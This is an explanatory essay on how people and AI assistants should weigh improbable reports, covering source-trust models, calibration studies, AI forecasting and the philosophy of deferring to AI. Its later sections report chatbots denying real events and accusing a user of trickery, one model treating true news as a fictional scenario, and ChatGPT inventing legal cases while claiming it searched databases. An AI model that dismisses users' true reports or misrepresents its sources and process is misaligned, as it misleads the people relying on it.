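Two people's beliefs can also move apart when neither treats a source's report as evidence that the opposite is true. Henderson and Gebharter, in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, use models like that of Bovens and Hartmann, in which an untrustworthy source is merely uninformative. If one source says yes and another says no, two people who trust different sources can move in opposite directions, even if they began with the same opinion of the claim. Different starting opinions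 are not enough to cause this if both people trust each source to the same degree.

Olsson reviews simulations by Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel of 285 kinds of groups whose members follow the Olsson–Angere rules. Every group polarised to some degree, and most polarised as far as they could. Preventing members from updating their trust only slowed the polarisation. Olsson thinks the main causes are that listeners judge reports by their expectations and allow for sources that are systematically wrong. He concludes that polarisation can be rational.

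The philosopher Kevin Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, objects that these models can't explain polarisation that people can foresee. A Bayesian's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they expect to have later. Before the third report, Ben thinks there is a 56% chance that the assistant will say yes, which would lower his estimate to 14%, and a 44% chance that it will say no, which would raise it to 27%. The weighted average is 20%, his current estimate. If he knew that the assistant would say yes, he should have lowered his estimate already. Yet people's opinions often drift in directions they could have predicted, as when they sort themselves into ideological groups. Dorst thinks polarisation can be rational, but he argues in *Rational Polarization* that defending this view means giving up some standard Bayesian assumptions. The simpler models still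 explain how Ann and Ben could reasonably diverge over a report that neither of them foresaw.

### How people judge claims and sources together

In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (2018), Collins, Hahn and colleagues tested whether people reason in either of these ways. In one experiment, 99 people, mostly recruited through Lund University mailing lists, rated how convincing they found six claims from 0 to 10. They then imagined hearing each claim from a particular person and rated it again. For example, they imagined either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict telling them that valium was one of the best remedies for a severe cough. Reliable sources raised the ratings by 1.8 points on average, and unreliable ones lowered them by 0.7. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 79 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online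 marketplace for small jobs, reliable sources raised the ratings by 2.2 points and unreliable ones lowered them by 1.7.

The falls in belief fit the Olsson–Angere model better, since a purely random source should never make a claim less believable. But participants may have had another reason to doubt the claim. If valium cured coughs, they would expect to hear about it from someone better qualified than a drug addict. Merdes and colleagues mention similar reasoning, the argument from ignorance, as a possible explanation when persuasion backfires.

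Collins and colleagues also asked 131 people to rate the sources' reliability before and after hearing the claims. Expected claims raised a source's rating by 0.45 points out of 10, and unexpected ones lowered it by 1.1. Among 79 people on Mechanical Turk, expected claims raised the rating by 0.5 points. Unexpected claims lowered it by 0.2, but that result was too uncertain to show whether they had any effect. The unexpected claims may have seemed less strange to that group. In the experiments on belief, their average starting rating was 3.0 in the Lund sample and 4.3 on Mechanical Turk.

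The last experiment is the most relevant to an assistant that makes one claim after another. The researchers asked 416 people on Mechanical Turk to rate a neutral claim, such as that a new medicine could prevent heart attacks and strokes. Some had first overheard the same person make an expected claim, some an unexpected one, and some no other claim. Nobody asked them about the person's reliability. The neutral claim scored 0.64 points higher after an expected claim than after an unexpected one. Most of this difference seems to be because the unexpected claim lowered ratings, since ratings after an expected claim were only 0.09 points higher than with no earlier claim. However, the comparison between an unexpected claim and no earlier claim narrowly missed the researchers' standard for a clear effect.

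These effects are small, but participants found the unexpected claims only doubtful, and few are likely to have thought them impossible. The sources were also human, and people may react differently to an AI.

A person's worldview can affect their trust in a source even when the source's claims don't conflict with that worldview. In the preregistered study *The effect of source credibility on the evaluation of statements* (2022), van der Miesen, van der Lande and colleagues played 176 people 24 short recordings of profound-sounding but meaningless statements about the cosmos. They attributed half the statements to a scientist and half to a spiritual guru, varying which statements each was credited with. Participants rated the truth of each statement from 1 to 6. The scientist's statements averaged 4.16, and the guru's 3.78.

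The gap between the two speakers' ratings depended on the listener's beliefs. People with stronger supernatural beliefs rated both speakers higher, especially the guru, so the gap was smaller. It was larger among people with a stronger belief in science, mainly because they rated the guru lower. Ratings of each speaker hardly changed during the experiment, perhaps because participants never learned whether a statement was true and the statements were too vague to seem either obviously right or absurd. The researchers note that the statements probably didn't challenge anyone's worldview. The results therefore show how much trust people bring to a report, but not how they react when the report seems impossible.

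### How trust recovers

Trust in the first source can recover if other sources agree with it. In Bovens and Hartmann's example, the claim has a prior of 30%, each source is 50% likely to be reliable, and an unreliable source answers at random, saying yes half the time. When one source says yes, trust in it falls from 50% to 38%. When a second, independent source agrees, trust in the first rises to 53%, and a third raises it to 61%. The yes-or-no question about the lost ship has a much lower prior, so five independent sources, including the first, would have to agree to bring trust in the first back to 91%.

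People follow roughly the same pattern. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, ran two experiments, each with 100 people. On average, participants thought a UK stock market crash within six months was about 30% likely. They then read that an economist was certain it would happen. Their trust in the economist fell, even though they now thought a crash more likely. When two more economists agreed, participants trusted the first one more, even though that economist had said nothing further. In the first experiment, some participants then learned that all three had studied at the same school, which had a bad reputation. Their belief in the crash and their trust in the economists both fell sharply.

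Bovens and Hartmann also found that two matching reports can be better evidence when they come from one instrument than from two. This happens when the instrument is probably unreliable and a random one would seldom give that result, because the repetition suggests that the results aren't random. If an instrument has a 10% chance of being reliable, and a random one has a 10% chance of giving that result, two matching reports have a likelihood ratio of 12 from one instrument and 4.5 from two. But the model assumes that an unreliable instrument's results are random and independent of each other, which isn't true of an AI with a systematic fault.

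### What one unbelievable claim costs the next

The user who asked whether the ship was in the remote square also wants to know whether it was carrying copper, which they think is 30% likely. The assistant answers yes to both questions. If the user asks about the copper first, their belief that the ship was carrying it rises to 89% under the Bovens–Hartmann formula. If they ask about the square first, they lose all trust in the assistant when it says yes, and their belief about the copper stays at 30%.

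A perfect Bayesian would reach the same beliefs whichever answer came first. If they heard the unbelievable claim second, they would go back and lower their belief about the copper to 30%. Merdes and colleagues point out that this requires remembering every past report and recalculating everything after each new one, which real people can't be expected to do. Someone who updates one step at a time will keep the belief they formed while they still trusted the assistant, so the order of the two answers matters.

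This calculation is the same whether or not the ship is in the square, so the assistant loses the user's trust even if it was right. If searchers then find the wreck there, the user's trust rises to 95%, and the user should now be 94% confident in the answer about the copper. If the search takes ten years, the user may ignore a source that was right for all that time.

Judging a source by whether its claims sound plausible is also a poor substitute for waiting to find out whether they are true. Merdes and colleagues simulated agents that each received ten reports about a claim from one source. On average, agents that updated their trust by either model were hardly more accurate than agents whose trust stayed fixed at about two-thirds. When the source always lied, all the agents were misled, because they started out trusting it and its lies were consistent. Telling the agents how often such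 claims were true in general helped them judge the source, but improved their beliefs about the claim much less.

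## When an AI should believe its own improbable conclusion

In the examples so far, only the listener has had doubts, but an assistant that calculates a high of 46°C for a town that has never passed 39°C also has reason to doubt the result. Before reporting the figure, the assistant needs to judge whether the week will really be that hot or its reasoning is wrong.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

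Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this problem in scientific reports on catastrophes. If a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, that is really the chance of the disaster provided the report's argument is sound. Readers want to know the chance of the disaster, whether or not the argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A be "the argument is sound". Then:

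P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. Suppose the argument looks solid and has only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The second half of the formula then comes to one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's own figure of one in a billion, which therefore adds almost nothing to the total. If the disaster did happen, a mistake in the report would be a much more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

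*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist speaking at an Oxford conference put the odds of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 1 in 10⁴⁰. No human argument is nearly that reliable. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal faced the scrutiny that top journals get. Many flawed papers never need retracting, so the share of papers with flaws is higher.

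Doubt about an argument pulls an extreme probability back towards what a person would have believed without the argument. If the argument gives a figure close to zero, almost any other figure is higher, and the reverse is true near 100%. Ord and colleagues accept the objection that doubt could move the probability either way, but only for middling probabilities.

Their own argument could be flawed too. They reply that even someone 90% sure that it is flawed should raise the estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million, because the remaining 10% chance that it is sound has such a large effect on the estimate.

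### A 99.9% argument for 46°C

Suppose the assistant's reasoning, if sound, makes it 99.9% certain that the town will reach 46°C, and that the reasoning has a 5% chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, it shows nothing, and the chance of 46°C goes back to 1 in 100,000. The formula gives:

0.999 × 0.95 + 0.00001 × 0.05 = 0.949

The assistant should be about 95% confident. Almost all the remaining doubt is about whether the argument has a flaw, so a cleverer version that yielded 99.99% would add less than a tenth of a percentage point. Halving the chance of a flaw would add two and a half points.

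This only works if the 5% is the right number. If it is how often the assistant's weather reasoning goes wrong in general, using it here repeats the mistake of judging a strange report by its source's overall error rate. In the same ten million weeks, 100 reach 46°C, and sound reasoning correctly predicts 95 of them. The assistant reasons badly in about 500,000 weeks, and if one in 500 of those errors leads it to predict 46°C, it makes 1,000 false predictions. Only 95 of the 1,095 predictions are right, or 9%, close to the 8% that the resident reached from outside.

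The general error rate of 5% would still apply to a prediction of 46°C only if flawed reasoning produced that answer as rarely as the weather does, about once in 100,000 weeks. Real mistakes rarely match the weather's frequencies so closely. The assistant should therefore check for the particular mistakes that could turn an ordinary week into 46°C, such as a misread digit or another town's data. If its checks catch 99% of these mistakes and never reject a sound prediction, ten false predictions remain beside the 95 true ones, and the assistant can be 90% confident. A general instruction to "think carefully" might catch far fewer mistakes.

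### Where to look for the flaw

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. A weather forecast rests on the physics of the atmosphere, a simplified picture of this region, and a great deal of arithmetic. The argument is sound only if all of them hold up:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct)

Calculations go wrong more often than people expect. In the hospital studies that Ord and colleagues review, staff got about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, though lives depended on them. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. An assistant can find many such errors by redoing the calculation with different code.

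A perfect calculation doesn't help if the model leaves something out. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old left out heat from radioactivity, which nobody had yet discovered, so rechecking the sums would never have exposed the error.

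Longer arguments have more places to fail. One safety analysis for an American particle collider put the risk of a particular disaster below two in a billion per year of operation, but its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed. An AI that made a mistake in 1% of its steps would get something wrong in 26% of its 30-step arguments. The collider had already run for five years when two researchers pointed out a gap in the case for its safety. The Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed, because nobody would be left to observe the Earth if it had been destroyed.

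A second argument helps most if it doesn't depend on the first. Two independent arguments, each with a 5% chance of being flawed, would both be flawed only 0.25% of the time. Ord and colleagues praise a later safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for combining arguments in this way. According to the analysis, any black holes would evaporate. Any that somehow didn't would be unlikely to lose their electric charge, and if some did lose it, dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

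### When the user's disbelief counts

A user's disbelief can be very weak evidence. Suppose the assistant has done its checks and is 90% confident that the temperature will reach 46°C, but the resident says it never gets that hot there. Nearly every resident would say this whether or not the heat was coming, so the remark has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The assistant has also already used the town's temperature history to arrive at its starting probability of 1 in 100,000. If it multiplied its odds by that figure again, its confidence would fall from 90% to about 0.009%, and almost no evidence could persuade it that a record was about to be broken.

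Now suppose the user ran the local weather station for 30 years, has read the same charts, and still disagrees. If she would object to 80% of the assistant's false predictions of 46°C but only 20% of its true ones, her objection has a likelihood ratio of 4 against the prediction. The assistant's odds fall from 9:1 to 9:4, or from 90% confidence to 69%.

A user's job title matters less than what she knows that the assistant doesn't. An expert who learned from the same textbooks as the assistant may only repeat its theory, including any mistake in it. A gardener with no training in meteorology might know that the thermometer supplying the data stands next to an air-conditioning vent. The assistant should ask why the user doubts the answer, because it can check a reason but can do little with a strong feeling. Even an objection that has no value as evidence may lead it to notice a mistake.

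### How well models know their own reliability

The formula requires an estimate of how likely the argument is to be sound, and models are often poor at estimating this. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, and asked how confident they were. Gemini 3 Flash's average confidence was 89%, and the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 50 percentage points. GPT-5 mini was less confident, at 67%, but its gap was 58 points.

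Wang and colleagues also tested whether the models acted on their stated confidence. A right answer earned one point, declining to answer earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost up to 100 points. A model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident when the penalty is 10, and at least 99% confident when it is 100. The models almost never declined, even when told to use their confidence to decide. When the researchers applied the rule to the models' stated confidence, GPT-5 mini's average score under heavy penalties, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. So its stated confidence contained useful information that the model hadn't used, although the number it stated may not have been its real estimate. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

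Stated confidence is also coarse. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, in several ways and found that users could set only 10 to 34 different confidence thresholds when the model wrote its confidence as a number. With one training method, half of the model's answers to coding problems shared its highest confidence value. A model that reports so few values is unlikely to distinguish a 1% chance of error from a 0.01% chance, and judging a near-impossible conclusion requires that distinction.

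Fan and colleagues got much finer estimates by calculating confidence from the relative probability the model gave to two special symbols, and training that figure directly. This produced 372 usable thresholds in mathematics and 932 in coding. The estimates also matched accuracy more closely on unfamiliar work. When the researchers trained models on coding and tested them on mathematics, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 12 points with the new method, compared with 17 to 34 points for written confidence.

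Training can also make a model's stated confidence match its accuracy much more closely. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on factual questions, with a reward of 2p − p² for a right answer stated with confidence p and −p² for a wrong one. If the model's true chance of being right is q, its expected reward is 2pq − p². This is highest when p equals q, which makes the reward a proper scoring rule. Training reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 38 points to 5, while accuracy rose slightly. The share of wrong answers given with more than 70% confidence fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

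In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues trained a model to write a marker in the middle of its reasoning whenever it was unsure of a fact. A small program then decided whether to look the fact up. The system ran a search for 88% of the questions the model had got wrong, compared with 15% before training. When an assistant reaches a strange conclusion, such a marker is better than a low confidence score at the end because it shows which step needs checking.

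Good average calibration doesn't establish whether a model should believe a near-impossible conclusion it has reached. Such conclusions make up a tiny share of any test, so a model could be well calibrated overall and still be wrong about most of them.

### How accurate AI forecasts are

The best AI systems now answer ordinary forecasting questions about as well as the best people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. The top system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites. Earlier in the year, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* found the best models 0.017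 points behind superforecasters on the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with an event counted as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, the superforecasters' reply, objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the AI systems are competing against old forecasts. The institute acknowledges this and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

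A contest with current human competitors gave a similar result. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters on the site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Professionals still took the top four individual places.

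These scores are less informative about forecasts that defy common opinion. ForecastBench shows its forecasters the current market price on market questions, so they can do well by staying close to it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 forecasters with the prices they had seen and found none that had demonstrably beaten those prices. The superforecasters hadn't either. A good record on market questions is therefore weak evidence that a system is right when it gives a 90% chance to something the market puts at 1%.

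### Probabilities below 1%

Forecasting contests reveal even less about very small probabilities. Suppose an event has a 1 in 10,000 chance. A forecaster who says 1% is wrong by a factor of 100, but will score on average only about 0.0001 Brier points worse than one who gives the true figure. The gap between AI and superforecasters in early 2026 was about 170 times larger. Contestants also have reasons to avoid extreme forecasts, and Metaculus' *FutureEval* notes that most winning bots limit how high or low their forecasts can go. But a bot that never goes below, say, 1% can't tell a user whether an event has a 1 in 100 or a 1 in 100,000 chance.

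Human markets also have trouble judging unlikely outcomes. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) examines bets on US inflation on the exchange Kalshi. In the third of cases where traders thought high inflation least likely, they gave it about a 0% chance an hour before the official figures came out, but it happened 7.7% of the time. That rate matches two cases out of 26, so it is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that an outcome priced near zero can still be a real risk.

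AI can also make the opposite mistake and take an extreme outcome too seriously. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked models for a range of possible values for quantities whose growth accelerates and may suddenly stop, such as epidemics and house prices in a bubble. In a simulated strategy game, more capable models gave better ranges for the near future but worse ones for the distant future, because they spotted the growth and set the top of the range as if it would continue. The more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions about the same games, where a forecast that is a million times too high is scored no worse than one slightly above the question's threshold.

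Claude Opus 4.6 was once asked to forecast prices during Brazil's hyperinflation of the 1980s. It wrote that a currency reform could stabilise prices, but it gave that possibility almost no weight and followed the trend. Its middle estimate was about seven million times too high. To use the formula, it would have had to assign the reform a probability and lower its forecast accordingly.

Being too cautious about extreme conclusions can also lead to errors. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems (a set of famous open questions in mathematics) that year. Alexander counts this forecast as a failure. One such failure proves little, since one in twenty events given a 5% chance should happen. But Alexander also says that forecasters have underestimated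 AI progress every year, which suggests a consistent bias in their view of the field.

### Chatbots that deny real events

Sometimes a user reports something true that the AI treats as impossible. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had early access to Google's Gemini 3, whose training data ended in 2024. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* recounts that the model, which had no internet connection, denied that it was 2025 and accused Karpathy of trickery. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* adds that Gemini repeatedly dismissed his attempts to prove the date. The king of Siam had treated the Dutch ambassador the same way. Once Gemini could search the web, it accepted the date and apologised.

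On 3 January 2026, the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. That morning, WIRED asked several free chatbots why it had happened. According to its article *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*, ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Claude also began by saying that, as far as it knew, the capture hadn't happened. But it said its knowledge ended in January 2025, searched for recent news and then summarised the morning's events correctly.

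The problem extends beyond breaking news. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), a post on the blog In That Howling Infinite, includes a user's account of a conversation with ChatGPT on 22 April 2026. The chatbot insisted that Eric Adams was still mayor of New York and told the user they were wrong to say that Zohran Mamdani had held the office since 1 January.

These denials seem to rest on an argument that the event can't have happened because the model has no record of it. That argument is certainly flawed for anything after the training data ends, since the record would be missing whether or not the event happened. In the formula, P(A) is zero, so the model has to rely on whatever else it knows, including the user's question. Far more people ask why the United States captured Maduro when it has done so than when it hasn't. Some users invent events to test or trick a chatbot, so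 the question doesn't prove the event happened, but it is a good reason to check.

Even before it searches, a model can use the date its training data ends. Companies usually release models months after that date, and people keep using them long afterward, so a model should expect the present to be later than anything in that data. It can also work out which facts are probably out of date. Adams's term was due to end at the end of 2025, so a model that had access to the current date in April 2026 had reason to doubt that he was still mayor.

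A search provides evidence that doesn't depend on the training data and is harder to fake than anything the user pastes into the conversation. This may be why Gemini accepted its own search results after rejecting Karpathy's proofs. But searches can return jokes and planted stories, and they help only if the model accepts what it finds. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a case where the model, while helping edit a newsletter about recent AI news, decided in its reasoning to treat the true events of 2025 as "a purely fictional scenario". One reader of a related post, *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, guessed that training the model to resist manipulation had made it suspicious of anything strange, though nobody there tested the idea.

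An assistant that can't search should give the date its information ends and say it can't tell whether the event has happened since.

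## Whether users should defer to an AI or weigh its word as evidence

Suppose the assistant has checked its forecast of 46°C and decided to report it. People usually either take a source's word or weigh it against what they already believe, as they do with doctors and weather presenters, and the resident will probably do the same rather than work out a likelihood ratio. Philosophers disagree about when each response is reasonable.

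### Trust by default, or trust for a reason

Reductionists hold that hearers need positive reasons to think a speaker is reliable, and that these reasons can't rest on what other people have said. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, this view goes back at least to Hume, and Elizabeth Fricker is among its modern defenders. The opposing view, held by Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century and C. A. J. Coady today, is that people may believe what they hear unless they have a reason to doubt it.

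Reductionists object that default trust would let people believe any anonymous blogger. Their opponents reply that small children learn from their parents long before they could have evidence that their parents are reliable, and that a traveller can reasonably believe a stranger's directions to a hotel.

Reductionists and non-reductionists about testimony agree that it is unreasonable to believe a report while you have an unanswered reason to think it false. A user's near-zero prior for the reported outcome seems to be such a reason. If it cancels the default trust that non-reductionists allow, the user needs positive evidence that the assistant is reliable, which reductionists require anyway. The two views therefore have much the same implications for reports of outcomes the user considers nearly impossible.

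An event's improbability alone doesn't cancel default trust in a report of it. Readers rightly believe a newspaper's report of a winning lottery number, even though that number was unlikely to win. Trust should lapse when the event is improbable and a false report of it is not much less probable than the event itself. A forecast of 46°C meets both conditions.

The case for default trust is also weaker when the speaker is an AI. Reid argued that God or nature had disposed people to tell the truth, to believe others, and to sense when someone shouldn't be trusted. A language model has no such natural honesty, though its developers may have trained it to be truthful. Reductionism is hard to satisfy here too, because most of what users know about an assistant's reliability is itself testimony from companies and testers. The resident can compare a year of forecasts with thermometer readings, but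 accuracy in ordinary weeks is weak evidence that a forecast of 46°C is right.

### Replacing one's own judgement

Linda Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, defends preemption, the view that an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons on a question instead of being added to them. She adapted the idea from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. On her account, someone is an authority for me if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out myself. She thinks that even a satellite navigation system can be an authority.

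The usual argument for preemption is that if an adviser is right more often than I am, I will do best by always following the adviser, and mixing in my own opinion will only make my record worse. Arnon Keren, another philosopher, objects that I could suspend judgement when we disagree, and so at least avoid a false belief. Zagzebski replies that an authority can also say the evidence is inconclusive, and I should follow that advice too. This reply works less well for an AI that seldom says the evidence is inconclusive. The models that Wang and colleagues tested almost never declined to answer, even when a wrong answer carried a heavy penalty.

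Thomas Grundmann gives a different argument in *Preemptive Authority*. An expert has normally considered all the evidence a layperson has, and has weighed it better. A layperson who adds that evidence to the expert's verdict will reach a slightly different belief from the expert's, and the difference will probably be a mistake, perhaps from counting the same evidence twice.

Grundmann compares the layperson's reasons to the way a widget looks under red light. Once a trustworthy colleague has explained the lighting, the widget's red appearance is no longer evidence that it is red, however many times someone looks. Likewise, if the assistant has already taken the town's record high into account, the resident can't use that record to argue against the forecast.

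The argument holds only if the layperson has no reason to think that they know something relevant that the expert doesn't, that the expert has strayed outside the subject, or that the evidence reasonably supports more than one answer. The first condition may often fail with an AI assistant, because the assistant knows about the user's situation only from what the user types and what it can look up. The gardener who knew that the town's thermometer stood next to an air-conditioning vent had evidence that the assistant lacked.

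### Two answers to the 46°C forecast

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects preemption for AI and defends a total evidence view, on which users should combine the AI's output with their own reasons. Suppose the assistant reports 90% confidence that the town will reach 46°C. If the resident treats it as an authority, they should also be 90% confident. If they combine the forecast with a prior of 1 in 100,000 and the false-report probability used earlier, they should be 8% confident. The resident might leave town for the week at 90% but only test the fan at 8%.

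The right answer depends on how the assistant arrived at its 90%. If its forecasts of 46°C aren't checked, they deserve 8% confidence, whatever figure it gives. If checks reject 99% of the false forecasts and none of the true ones, the 90% is accurate, and a resident who knows this should accept it, whether they defer to the assistant or weigh its word as evidence.

So preemption and total evidence differ mainly when the user doesn't know how good the assistant's checks are. If the resident initially thinks the assistant is equally likely to have good checks or none, they should be about 15% confident in a forecast of 46°C, not halfway between 8% and 90%. An assistant without checks forecasts 46°C about eleven times as often as one with good checks, so the forecast is evidence that the checks are missing.

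The track-record argument has a weakness, because a user who judges an assistant by its general record could defer to it on questions where it is worse than they are. Over ten million weeks, a resident who always says that the town won't reach 46°C will be wrong 100 times. The unchecked assistant misses ten of the hot weeks and raises 1,000 false alarms, so it is wrong 1,010 times. By Zagzebski's own test, it isn't an authority on whether the town will reach 46°C, even if it is much better than the resident at forecasting ordinary weather. With the checks, it is wrong only 20 times and passes the test.

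Under Lange's own rule, users should withhold or reconsider deference if the question falls outside the area where the AI has proved itself, if the AI shows bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, or if they have evidence that it plausibly missed. Otherwise they should defer, so the rule is close to preemption in ordinary cases. A forecast seven degrees above the record is arguably outside the tested area, so the resident shouldn't simply defer to it. But the rule doesn't give a probability to use instead. Withholding deference could mean believing 8% or nothing at all, and choosing between these requires an estimate of how often such forecasts are false.

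### Noticing an authority's gross errors

Preemption seems to leave people helpless when an authority says something absurd. Suppose a trusted doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. Under preemption, the patient's own medical opinions no longer count, so the patient seems to have no grounds for refusing. Zagzebski answers that an outrageous belief can be a reason to stop treating someone as an authority. Grundmann thinks she can't say this, because the patient would be using the reasons that the doctor's authority had ruled out.

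His own answer is that an expert's verdict replaces only those of the layperson's reasons that fall within the expert's subject. The patient told to take 4,000 pills an hour has never heard of anyone doing so, which suggests that other doctors would disagree. Someone who hears a forecast of falling potatoes can reject it using ordinary physics, since potatoes grow underground and the wind is unlikely to pick them up. If a friend works out that five people sharing a bill of €242 owe €450 each, logic is enough to reject the answer, because a share can't be larger than the whole.

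Grundmann applies this answer to eight outrageous judgements and finds that laypeople can reject six of them. They can reject the other two only if they have access to other experts. Jennifer Lackey, a critic of preemption, describes a trusted pastor who tells his community that women are morally inferior to men. Grundmann accepts that if the community were cut off from all other moral authorities, its members would be rational to believe the pastor. He says that rational beliefs are sometimes false, but a critic could reasonably take his concession as a reason to reject the theory.

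The absurdity of a statement seems to be evidence that the expert has slipped, though Grundmann denies this too. An expert who slips hasn't weighed the evidence properly in that answer, so it's wrong to argue that the answer already takes the layperson's evidence into account. If doctors occasionally say "4,000" when they mean "4", and almost never prescribe 4,000 pills, a patient who hears "4,000" has good reason to suspect a slip. Similarly, the rarity of 46°C should make the resident suspect a misread digit, even if the assistant knows far more about weather.

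Grundmann concedes that people with only weak evidence of someone's expertise may sometimes reject a claim because it is outrageous. Many users are in this position with an AI's most extreme conclusions. Lange worries that users will mistake an AI's general success for infallibility and assume that it has already considered their objections. He adds that professionals who always defer may lose the skill they need to catch its errors.

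### When the layperson is wrong

The total evidence view has the opposite problem, since it can let a confident layperson overrule a better judge. Grundmann's example is the Monty Hall puzzle. A game-show contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it and lets the contestant switch. Switching raises the chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3, but in the studies Grundmann cites, about 85% of people stay with their first choice because the two doors seem equally good.

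Suppose someone is 99.9% sure that switching doors makes no difference in the Monty Hall problem, and an AI that answers such questions correctly 99% of the time tells them to switch. The AI's answer has a likelihood ratio of 99, which raises their belief that switching helps from 0.1% to only about 9%. After weighing all their evidence, they are still 91% sure of something false, whereas someone who deferred to the AI would be right.

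A defender of total evidence can reply that the 99.9% confidence was never justified. If this person checked their past answers to similar puzzles and found that one in ten of their near-certainties had been wrong, they should have started with a 10% chance that switching helps. The same report would then raise that chance to 92%. But people who are bad at a subject are often bad at noticing it, as Grundmann points out, citing psychological research by Justin Kruger and David Dunning.

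The resident's doubt about 46°C is better founded, because it rests partly on temperatures anyone can look up, while the contestant's rests on a feeling that the doors must be equal. Before overruling an AI, users should ask what their near-zero prior rests on. A long record of relevant cases deserves weight if the AI hasn't already used it, but a strong impression deserves little in a subject where such impressions often mislead. The impression may also persist after the person has accepted the truth. For example, adding 12 metres to a rope that fits tightly around the Earth's equator would lift it about 1.9 metres off the ground all the way round, which still feels wrong to many people who have done the sum.

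### Declining to be persuaded

Users who weigh an AI's word as evidence don't have to accept every argument they can't answer. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a Slate Star Codex post, Scott Alexander describes reading the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky when he was young. The book seemed obviously correct, then the rebuttals did, and then the replies to the rebuttals. Alexander stopped going back and forth only after reading other cranks, who were almost as convincing and contradicted one another. Since they couldn't all be right, he concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history and accepted the views of archaeology professors instead.

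Alexander calls this attitude epistemic learned helplessness and justifies it with Bayes' rule. If false arguments convince him as often as true ones, a convincing argument has a likelihood ratio of 1, and he should keep his prior. He still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, but thinks many people are right to be warier, because any clever talker could convince them of anything. An AI that can argue fluently about every subject gives almost everyone a reason to be this cautious.

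Alexander goes too far when he says he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that such an argument was right. An argument with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the prior unchanged rather than lowering it to zero. A person can also ignore an argument without ignoring its source. A resident who can't follow 30 pages of meteorology can skip them and still raise their estimate of the chance of 46°C to 8%, because that figure doesn't depend on the argument.

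Alexander accepts that helplessness has a drawback. People without it are more likely to believe Velikovsky or join terrorists, but he thinks only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong. If everyone dismissed strange arguments, a true and surprising one could never spread.

### Whether an AI can testify at all

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to treat a language model as a witness or an authority. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus argues that a chatbot's output only resembles testimony. A witness must know something and report it sincerely, and he argues that chatbots can do neither because they have no beliefs in the usual sense. He also thinks they could never be authorities, because they model only how people talk, not the world. In one of his examples, a judge fined two lawyers in 2023 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. ChatGPT's replies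 to one of them had included the claim that it found the cases in legal databases, which it had no way of searching.

Assistants can now search for sources, and the best AI forecasting systems match superforecasters. Whether or not AI systems have beliefs, their answers are accurate enough to be useful evidence on many subjects.

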